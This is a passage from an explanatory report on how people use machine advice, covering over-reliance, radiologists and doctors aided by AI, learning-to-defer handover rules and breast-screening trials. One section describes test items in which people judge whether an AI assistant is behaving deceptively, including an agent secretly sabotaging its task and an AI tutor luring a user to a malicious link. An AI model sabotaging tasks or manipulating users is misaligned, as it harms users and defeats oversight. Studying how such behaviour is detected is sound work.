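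The AI was also anchored, even though it had been instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases where it had received those answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had not received a doctor's answers, its list matched a doctor's three diagnoses in only 3% of cases. Because a second opinion is worth much less when it borrows from the first, designers could run the model on the case alone and hold back its answer until the doctor has given theirs.

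### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following machine advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right.

| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

How often people agree with a machine does not measure how well they use its advice. Suppose a machine is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two doctors each agree with it 80 times. One accepts all 80 right answers and rejects all 20 wrong ones, and is therefore right on all 100 cases. The other accepts 60 of the right answers and all 20 wrong ones, and is right on only 60.

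Even the four-cell table can mislead if nobody recorded the person's first answer. In the earlier X-ray example, the doctor was right on 80 cases and the machine on 85, and both were wrong on the same five. If the doctor never looked at the machine's advice, they would still agree on 75 cases, and the five shared errors would appear in the table as over-reliance. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer and the advice are the same.

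Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore used a stricter method, which counts only the cases where the person and the machine disagree. It measures how often people keep a right answer when the machine is wrong, which is *p* in the switching rule, and how often they give up a wrong answer when the machine is right, which is 1 − *q*. The radiologists reading knee scans in the study by Campagner and colleagues, who tended to resist advice of any kind, kept their right answers 91% of the time and gave up their wrong ones 16% of the time.

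Asking people how much they trust a machine cannot replace measuring these rates. Raees and Papangelis note that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and may have to rely on one they distrust. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 97% of the doctors who received advice after assessing the case themselves said it had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Yet their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw the advice, and rose in 36%.

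### Radiologists and chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how experts use advice. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford and estimated the probability of various conditions. They did so with or without predictions from a model called CheXpert, and with or without the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. CheXpert had been trained only on X-rays, so the history gave the radiologists information that the model lacked.

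Some radiologists assessed different patients under each of the four conditions. Others assessed the same patients under all four, at least two weeks apart, and a third group assessed each patient first without the machine's prediction and then with it. The researchers judged all answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

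The machine alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. In practice, when radiologists saw the machine's predictions, their own assessments moved about 18% closer to them but on average became no more accurate. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

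The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The machine's predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent, and hurt when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but hurt those who were already confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong. More information should not make people less accurate, on average, if they use it correctly.

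Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with a formula for how a radiologist combines the two sources:

reported odds = (machine's evidence)ᵇ × (radiologist's own odds)ᵈ

The machine's evidence is the factor by which its prediction would change the odds. The formula gives the right answer if *b* and *d* are both 1 and this factor reflects only what the radiologist does not already know. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the machine's evidence far too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

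These two mistakes can pull in opposite directions. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist then says 70% and the machine 80%:

| What the machine's prediction draws on | Right answer | Answer from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Only evidence that the radiologist lacks | 90% | 75% |
| Only evidence that the radiologist has already used | 70% | 75% |

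In the first row, the radiologist adjusts their judgement too little in response to the machine's advice. In the second, they should not adjust it at all, but they do, because they count the same evidence twice.

Double counting explains why uncertain predictions do harm. If 10% of patients have a condition, a machine's estimate of 30% nearly quadruples the odds of it. But that estimate may be based on a shadow that the radiologist has already examined and dismissed. In the experiment, radiologists who saw predictions between 20% and 60% raised their estimates on average, when correct use of the predictions would have lowered those estimates.

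The researchers told the radiologists that the machine used only the X-ray, showed them 50 examples of its output and tested their understanding of the instructions, so ignorance of how it worked is not an obvious explanation. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a newer model would probably have been more accurate, but a radiologist using it could still count the same evidence twice.

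### Which radiologists benefit

On the two main conditions, 48% of the radiologists did improve with the machine's predictions, so a hospital might hope to give the machine only to those who would benefit. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) looked for ways to identify them, using data from the same experiment on 140 radiologists and 15 diagnostic tasks.

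Error was the gap between a radiologist's probability and the specialists', on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the machine, radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. The machine's effect ranged from reducing error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI before did not predict who would benefit.

Radiologists' skill did not reliably predict how much they improved with AI help. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more. But a radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases without AI will probably do better on them the second time, whether or not AI helps. When the researchers measured skill and improvement on separate sets of cases, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Other claims that weaker workers gain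 the most from AI should be checked in the same way.

The machine's accuracy did matter, as larger errors led to worse results overall and on half of the individual conditions. Knowing one's own limits may matter too. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

Results elsewhere in radiology are mixed. The German and Swedish screening programmes found more cancers with machine support, but they also changed who read which scans and when. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement from machine support for either junior or senior radiologists.

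### Doctors with language models

The first well-known trial of doctors advised by a language model was discouraging, even though doctors might be expected to make better use of advice from a system that can discuss a case as well as classify it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors up to six difficult written cases. All the doctors could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

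Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Two later trials also measured all three:

| Trial | Doctor alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, advice first | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, advice second | 75% | 87% | 82% |
| Pakistani trial of trained doctors | 43% | about 83% | 71% |

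The figures for Goh and colleagues are medians and the others are averages. In *From Tool to Teammate* the model's median was about 90%. None of the trials shows synergy, but the later ones show much larger gains over the doctor alone.

*From Tool to Teammate* used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial, which makes the two fairly easy to compare. In the first trial, doctors had to work out what to ask GPT-4. In the second, they pasted in the whole case and received a full analysis, so no one missed the model's answer by asking a poor question. That may explain much of the improvement. But more of the doctors in the second trial also used generative AI at least weekly (39%, compared with 16% in the first). Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompting as a reason for the first trial's result, but that trial did not test this, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

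The second trial's comparison with unaided doctors also has a weakness. The 75% comes from the doctors' first answers, before they received advice, so when they answered again they had a second look at each case as well as the AI's help.

The Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, found the largest gain. All the doctors took a course on using AI, and then some were randomly given access to GPT-4o. The researchers stress the value of this training, but because every doctor received it, the trial cannot separate its effect from the model's. The unaided doctors also scored much lower than those in the American trials, which left more room for improvement.

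Advice can also help with decisions that have no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 American doctors decided how to treat and follow up patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

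### When the advice is wrong

The same Pakistani approach to training did not fully protect doctors from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

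Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The researchers made half the advice wrong, far more than a hospital would accept, so the trial shows that trained doctors can be misled but not how often this would happen in practice. The trial also had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

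People who agree with a machine's wrong advice would sometimes have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Over-reliance therefore accounts for at most about 17 points of the 55.8%, and the study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

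Overall, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. However, the unaided doctors were not allowed to look anything up, and at least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### From better decisions to healthier patients

Written and simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask and which tests to order. A large trial with real patients took place at 16 Penda Health clinics in Kenya, where a language model called AI Consult runs inside the electronic medical record. In an earlier study at the same company, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

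*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in 2026, then tested whether patients benefited. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who are trained clinicians but not doctors, to work with or without the tool, and followed 9,691 of their patients. The tool improved decisions and medical notes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But the medical news site ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

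Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician decides. The whole trial had only about 200 treatment failures, so better decisions could have prevented a few without making a detectable difference. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that higher scores on diagnostic reasoning mean healthier patients.

### Explanations

Explaining a machine's answers often makes the wrong ones more convincing as well as the right ones, even though seeing its reasons might help people notice when they are bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which people and the machine were about equally accurate. Advice produced synergy, but explanations did not increase it. They made people more likely to accept the machine's answer whether or not it was right.

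Raees and Papangelis cite experiments in which the two most common kinds of explanation, highlighting the facts that influenced an answer and showing similar past cases, did not improve appropriate reliance. Some researchers found that explanations caused over-reliance. Explanations can also be wrong when the answer is right, which may lead people to reject good advice.

Language models can give fuller reasons, and these look more promising. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment with 2,020 assessments by radiologists, accuracy was 12.2% higher with step-by-step reasoning than with no help, 7.2% higher than with the model's answer alone, and 9.7% higher than with a comparison of several possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning may have worked best because radiologists can check it against the image. But if the model is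 usually right, reasoning that persuades people without helping them check will also raise average accuracy. Researchers would need to look separately at the cases where the model was wrong to tell which explanation is correct.

Explanations take time to read and can persuade people of something false. The experiments reviewed earlier suggest that people may need feedback on outcomes to learn which explanations to distrust.

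### Making people think first

A second remedy is to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this with 199 participants: asking people for their own answer first, making them wait for the advice, and showing it only on request. As a group, these designs led to less over-reliance than showing the advice and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others.

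Raees and Papangelis also list this approach, known as cognitive forcing, among the few that have improved appropriate reliance. It helps partly because checking advice takes effort, and people do it only when it seems worthwhile. For example, they are less likely to accept a wrong suggestion about an email to their boss than one about the mood of a tweet.

Making people answer before they see the machine's advice takes time and irritates them, and a doctor with a full waiting room may not tolerate either. It also does not always improve decisions. If the machine is much better than the person, a firm first opinion can lead the person to reject more correct advice, which may outweigh the benefit of rejecting wrong advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the doctors who had to answer first did no better than those who did not.

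### Narrowing the options

A third remedy is to have the machine narrow the options to a list from which the person must choose, so that the person does not have to judge the machine's advice. To build the list, designers take past cases with known answers and find a cut-off that the machine's score for the right answer exceeded in, say, 95% of them. For each new case, the list contains every option that scores above the cut-off. If new cases resemble the old ones, the right answer will be on the list about 95% of the time. The list is longer when the machine's predictions are less certain.

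Suppose a doctor choosing among all possible diagnoses is right 80% of the time. If a machine's shortlist contains the right diagnosis in 95% of cases, and the doctor picks it in 90% of those cases, accuracy rises to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. A stricter cut-off makes the list shorter and the choice easier, but leaves out the right diagnosis more often. If the list contains it in 85% of cases and the doctor picks it in 93% of those, accuracy falls to 79%, slightly worse than with no list.

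Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, ran a study with 2,751 people. Participants did better when they had to choose from the machine's list of options than when they could also choose something else, evidently because they overruled the machine when they shouldn't have.

A person who must choose from the machine's list cannot give the right answer if the list omits it, even when they know it. This stops experts from correcting the machine in "broken leg" cases, where they have decisive information that the machine lacks. The restriction may be acceptable when sorting pictures, but a doctor could hardly agree to it without some way to appeal. On a yes-or-no question, narrowing the options also stops being advice, because the machine either leaves one option and so makes the decision, or leaves both and gives no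 help.

### When advice works

Advice can produce synergy when the person has information that the machine lacks and can tell when the advice is wrong. The X-ray experiment shows that the first condition is not enough. Clinical history made radiologists more accurate, so it gave them useful information that CheXpert lacked. But radiologists with the history gained no more from the machine's predictions than those without it, because they could not tell which predictions the extra information should lead them to reject.

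The second condition is easier to meet when the person knows what information the machine lacks. The loan officer in the earlier example has read in a letter that the applicant's employer is about to close, and knows that the model does not use letters as input. So the officer has a reason to overrule this estimate but not to distrust the model's others. A radiologist assessing the same shadow that the machine has analysed has no such clue about when to overrule it.

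Augmentation requires less, because if the machine is much better than the person, people can gain a great deal by following it most of the time, as the doctors in Pakistan did, even if they rarely catch its mistakes. But they would usually do even better by always following it, so the case for asking them to decide has to rest on something other than average accuracy.

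## How can a system choose which cases to hand to a person?

A system should hand over a case when the person is more likely than the machine to get it right, by enough to justify the person's time. This is hard to do because the system has to choose before the person has looked at the case. Many systems therefore rely only on the machine's confidence, which is a poor guide to how well the person would do.

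### The confidence threshold

The simplest rule is to let the machine decide every case on which its confidence reaches a cut-off, say 70%, and have a person decide the rest. Designers need no records of human performance to use this rule, and they can move the cut-off to suit the number of people available. It can also work well, as it did in the simulation of German breast screening by Leibig and colleagues.

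But a case that is hard for the machine may be just as hard for the person. Suppose a hospital has 100 X-rays of three kinds, and the machine's confidence matches its accuracy on each kind:

| X-rays | Number | Machine is right | Doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 97% | 94% |
| Blurred | 20 | 60% | 58% |
| Showing an old injury | 20 | 78% | 92% |

On average, the machine alone would be right on 85.8 of the 100 images and the doctor alone on 86.4. With a cut-off of 70%, the doctor reads the 20 blurred images but does no better on them than the machine. The total falls to 85.4, so the hospital pays for 20 readings and gets slightly worse results. Raising the cut-off to 80% adds the images with old injuries and lifts the total to 88.2, but the doctor then has to read 40 images, including the 20 blurred ones where the readings don't help.

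### Comparing the machine with the person

A better rule compares the two members on each case. Let *m* be the probability that the machine is right, *h* the probability that the person is right, and *c* the cost of asking the person, measured on the same scale. A decision by the machine is worth *m* and a decision by the person is worth *h* − *c*, so the system should hand over the case when:

*h* − *c* > *m*

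Setting *c* to 0.05 means the hospital would have the doctor read 20 X-rays to gain one more right answer. For an X-ray with an old injury, *h* − *c* is 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87, which is more than the machine's 0.78, so the doctor should read it. For a blurred X-ray, *h* − *c* is 0.53, which is less than the machine's 0.60, so the machine should keep the case even though it will often be wrong. The machine should also keep the clear images. The system then gets 88.6 right with 20 readings, which is more than either the machine or the doctor gets right alone.

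The confidence threshold is a special case of this rule. If the person were equally accurate on every case, *h* − *c* would be a fixed number, and the system would hand over every case where *m* was below it.

If the doctor has time for only a fixed number of cases, the system can hand over those with the highest *h* − *m*. If some errors are worse than others, as a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary recall, the system should compare the expected harm from each member's errors instead of their chances of being right.

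Even the best version of the rule can use only what the machine can observe. In the earlier loan example, the letter about the employer's closure was not in the model's data, so the application looked like any other with a 10% risk. A rule can learn that people do better on a certain kind of case, but it can't pick out a case in which a person has decisive information that isn't reflected in the machine's data.

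### Learning the rule from past cases

In practice nobody knows *h* and *m* in advance. "Learning to defer" is a family of methods that estimate them, directly or indirectly, from past cases. Designers could train the machine first and add a handover rule afterwards, but David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) to train the two together. For each past case, their model produces an answer and a probability of deferral, *s*. Training then reduces the total of:

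(1 − *s*) × machine's loss + *s* × (person's loss + *c*)

When *s* is close to 1 for some kind of case, the machine's mistakes on those cases hardly count, so training can concentrate on the cases the machine will keep. This may make the machine less accurate overall but the person and machine together more accurate, as happened with the machine that Greenwood and colleagues designed for its human partner.

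Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), treat "defer" as one more answer that a classifier can choose. The classifier gives every possible answer a score, and the scores add up to 1. For each past case, the loss is:

−log(score of the correct answer) − log(score of "defer")

The second term counts only if the person got the case right. Over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when each answer's score equals its probability divided by 1 + *h*, and the score of "defer" is *h* / (1 + *h*). Suppose a patient has a 55% chance of being ill, and a doctor is right about such patients 70% of the time. The best scores are 0.32 for "ill", 0.26 for "healthy" and 0.41 for "defer", so the case goes to the doctor. If the doctor were right only half the time, "ill" would score 0.37 and "defer" 0.33, so the machine would decide. "Defer" has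 the highest score exactly when *h* exceeds the probability of the machine's best answer, which is the earlier rule with no cost of asking. Mozannar and Sontag proved that training on this loss leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

Both methods need past cases with both the correct answer and the person's answer. Few organisations have both. Banks lack outcomes for the loans they refuse, and a hospital may record a final diagnosis but not what each doctor first thought. The human answers should also come from people working under the same conditions as in the new system. If doctors had far more time when they gave their answers, or had already seen another machine's advice, the estimate of *h* will be inaccurate.

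People can also write the rule themselves. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), 240 online workers looked for keywords to identify comments on which an abuse-detection model could be trusted. They searched for a word, saw how the model judged comments containing it, and decided whether to add it to a list. The model could then flag a comment only if it contained a listed word. Lai and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged comments that were abusive.

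With a model trained on comments from the same source, the combination had higher precision than either the model alone or a simple filter that flagged every comment with a listed word. With a model trained on different data, its precision was still higher than the model's but not the filter's. The study tested where to trust a machine but did not test human review, because nobody looked at the comments that fell outside the rules. Some such limit is still needed. When the researchers let their model report comments on one Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to turn it off because it raised too many false alarms.

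### When the person or the workload changes

A learned rule fits the people whose answers trained it. Suppose a trainee who is right on only 75% of X-rays with old injuries replaces the doctor in the example. If nobody updates the rule, the system will keep handing over those 20 images, and the total will fall from 88.6 to 85.2, slightly below what the machine would have scored alone.

A heavier workload can have the same effect. If the hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a day in the same proportions, the rule hands over 200. A doctor with time for 150 must either leave some waiting or read faster. If hurrying lowers the doctor's accuracy on old injuries from 92% to 82%, *h* − *c* drops to 0.77, just below the machine's 0.78, so handing over those cases is no longer worthwhile. The mix of cases also changes. A doctor who once saw mostly clear images now sees none, so accuracy measured on the old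 mix may not apply to the new one.

The system also stops collecting the evidence that would reveal these changes. Once it is running, people answer only the cases it hands to them, so nobody finds out how they would have done on the rest. Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti (2024), in *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, point out that learning to defer normally uses a fixed set of past data and so produces a fixed model. Their proposed alternative, BRIDGET, keeps learning and passes control back and forth:

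- At first the person makes every decision. The machine learns from each one and asks the person to reconsider when it has good grounds to disagree.
- The machine takes over once it has seen enough cases and its recent record is good, provided the person agrees.
- While in charge, it returns cases on which its confidence, adjusted for its recent record, is low. It also returns a random selection of the others.
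- If it has to return too many cases, or its record worsens, the person can take back control.

The random checks matter most here because they show how well the machine does on cases it would otherwise have decided by itself. They take time, but checking a small share of cases may be enough to reveal a change. BRIDGET also has a weakness. It treats the person's final decisions as correct, so its record measures how often the machine agrees with the person, and it cannot identify cases where the machine is better. Mazzoni and colleagues describe the design but had not yet tested it.

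### A test with a strong machine

Most tests of handover rules have used narrow tasks and fairly weak machines. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range, with 1,886 questions from nine sources on general and specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long texts, puzzles and the detection of deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. The machine, a small 2025 OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times, and the study used its most frequent answer. At least three people, from more than 420 recruited online, also answered each question.

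The researchers dropped one source because the machine was right on 98.3% of its questions. They used 40% of the rest to calibrate confidence and set the cut-offs, and tested the rules on the other 952 questions:

| | Questions | Share | Machine's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 41.0% | 81% |
| Only the machine right | 266 | 27.9% | 77% |
| Only the people right | 85 | 8.9% | 65% |
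| Neither right | 211 | 22.2% | 52% |

The machine alone answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and a majority vote of the people answered 49.9% correctly. Always choosing correctly between the two would have scored 77.8%. The best rules based on confidence scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or four questions, better than the machine alone.

The last column of the table shows why they gained so little. The machine was least confident on questions that neither it nor the people could answer, so as the cut-off falls, the system hands over mostly those. The machine's confidence was only moderately low on the 85 questions that only the people had right, and the system gave people just nine of them. The scores imply that it also gave them about five questions that only the machine had right. Handing over 11% of the human-only-right cases and only 2% of the machine-only-right ones is good discrimination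 by the standard of the switching rule, but the system handed over too few questions to gain much. A looser cut-off would not have solved the problem, because even the best one, chosen using the test answers, would have scored only 69.5%.

Both rules that reached 69.3% used the person's confidence as well as the machine's. When the machine's confidence was below the cut-off, they required a person's answer too, but sometimes still kept the machine's. A simpler rule that used only the machine's confidence scored 69.2%. A gain of three or four questions in 952 could easily be chance. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had about a 5% probability of detecting an effect so small.

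The machine's confidence was no help in deciding which deception questions to hand to a person. In these questions, people read a conversation and judged whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The machine was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and recalibration cannot fix that, because no cut-off can separate two groups with the same scores. Yet people could add the most on these questions, which made up 19% of the test but a third of the cases that only the human got right. In one of the three deception sets, where an AI agent might be secretly sabotaging its task, a perfect choice between person and machine would have scored 79.7%, compared with 57.8% for the machine alone, but the rules achieved none of that gain.

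The errors did follow patterns that a better rule might use. In another deception set, people detected when an assistant was coaxing personal details out of someone, while the machine detected technical threats such as suspicious links. Among the fact-checking questions, those that only people got right needed a single lookup, and the machine did better when the answer depended on a chain of facts. A rule based on question type could in principle send each question to whichever of the two is more likely to get it right, as learning to defer is meant to do. Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the questions afterwards and did not test a rule based on them.

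The results might differ with other people and other machines. The participants were not experts, although some questions required graduate-level science. They could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone, and this help may have made their errors more like the machine's. In an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues (2025), which Xu and colleagues used to plan their own, people scored 80.6%, the machine 87.7% and the combination 89.3%. The gap between people and machine was 7 points in that study and 19 in the newer one.

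### Helping people with the cases they receive

If people do badly on the cases they receive, helping them might raise *h* enough to make handing over worthwhile. Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on the questions about which the machine was least confident. One group saw the machine's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Another saw the question split into subtasks. The machine answered every subtask, people supplied their own answers where its confidence was below 80%, and the machine then combined the answers into a final one.

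The table gives the number of right answers on the 122 test questions, using majority votes where several people answered:

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | Machine alone | People shown two answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 20 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Puzzles and reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
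| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| **All** | **122** | **43** | **46** | **47** | **36** |

Showing people two candidate answers improved individual answers more than majority answers. When each person's answer was counted separately, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the machine's 37.7%. But most of the improvement came from questions the machine got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points, compared with 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, a rise that could be chance. People chose one of the machine's suggestions 61% of the time even when its own answer was wrong. They also tended to favour the first suggestion when the second was correct. The suggestions therefore made people's answers more like the machine's, although the purpose of handing over a case is to get a different judgement.

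Giving people subtasks worked when a question could be split into separate lookups. For example, finding a politician who took up a post in the year of two other events takes several searches, and a person can do each one independently. People contributed little to the apparent success on long stories, where they answered only 0.5% of the subtasks and the final score was the same as the machine's.

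A system that chooses which parts of a case to hand to a person can leave out the part that matters. The method got every deception question wrong because the machine divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about it. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. The machine produced ten subtasks about gardening, and none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. On graduate-level science, the machine sometimes answered every subtask with high confidence and still reached the wrong conclusion, so it did not ask a person to correct it. The causes of these failures are clear, though there were too few questions of each type for the exact scores to mean much.

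### One reader or two

Randomised trials with real patients in breast screening offer much stronger evidence on sorting cases. Sweden, like Germany, normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested software called Transpara, which determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with the software, and analysed the results of all but 19.

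The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that one radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were to look at the marks only after reading the images unaided. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists, as in standard reading.

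This differs from an ordinary confidence threshold, which would give people the cases in the middle of the scale. Here the most human attention goes to the images that the software rates as most suspicious, since those are where a reading is most likely to find a cancer. The safety analysis shows how unevenly cancers were spread. The last column assumes 50 readings an hour, the researchers' own estimate of a radiologist's speed:

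| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | About half an hour |

Over the whole trial, only 7.2% of women in the software group had a score of 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in that group and 109,692 in the other group, a reduction of 44.2%. Almost all of the reduction came from leaving out the second reader. Radiologists found 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, while the number of women recalled unnecessarily was nearly the same (772 and 765). The trial did not time the readings, so the reduction in reading hours may be larger or smaller than 44%.

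The main question was whether the new method missed more cancers. Its measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the answer in January 2026:

| | With the software | Standard reading |
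|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20% in return for less work. An 18% increase is just inside that limit, so the trial shows that the new method is "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than the agreed margin. The trial does not show that the software reduces interval cancers, because the data are also compatible with an increase.

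The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it should be interpreted carefully. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. Radiologists with the software found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), according to the figures in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some that would never have caused harm. Most were small and invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reason for some optimism. Longer follow-up would be needed to settle whether the earlier detection is beneficial.

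The trial also changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of sorting. Sorting explains the reduced workload but is unlikely to explain the extra cancers detected. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which a second reader detected about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, so removing that reader from most examinations should, if anything, reduce the number found. The gain more likely came from the marks and the visible scores. The researchers showed radiologists the scores because they expected this to make them look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones.

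MASAI had no machine-only group, so it cannot show synergy, but the radiologists clearly did more than approve the software's selections. They recalled only 39% of the women in the top 1% of risk scores, and recalling all of them would have brought many healthy women back for tests. However, the software's cut-offs were designed for use with a radiologist and would have been different in a system meant to work alone. The trial also took place at one reading centre, with mostly experienced radiologists and one brand of software.

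### Leaving images unread

Radiologists spent 100 hours reading images from low-risk women for each cancer they found, which raises the question of whether anyone should read those images at all. If the Swedish radiologists in the safety analysis had skipped every examination scored 1 to 7, they would have cut their remaining readings by about two-thirds and missed six of the 244 cancers. Whether saving that time would justify missing those cancers depends on what else the radiologists would do with it, which *c* represents in the handover rule.

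A Spanish trial tested this step on the images of 31,301 women (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*). Each woman's images went through standard reading by two radiologists and, in parallel, through a process in which the software excluded low-risk examinations from human reading. Comparing both methods on the same women removes any difference between groups. With the software, radiologists read only about a third of the examinations (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*).

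According to the summary on cancer.fr, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8%, and the trial failed its test of non-inferiority on that measure. The recall rate rose with ordinary two-dimensional mammograms and stayed stable with three-dimensional images. The software could therefore safely take over much of the reading if judged by detection, but not if judged by recalls, because more healthy women had to return for tests.

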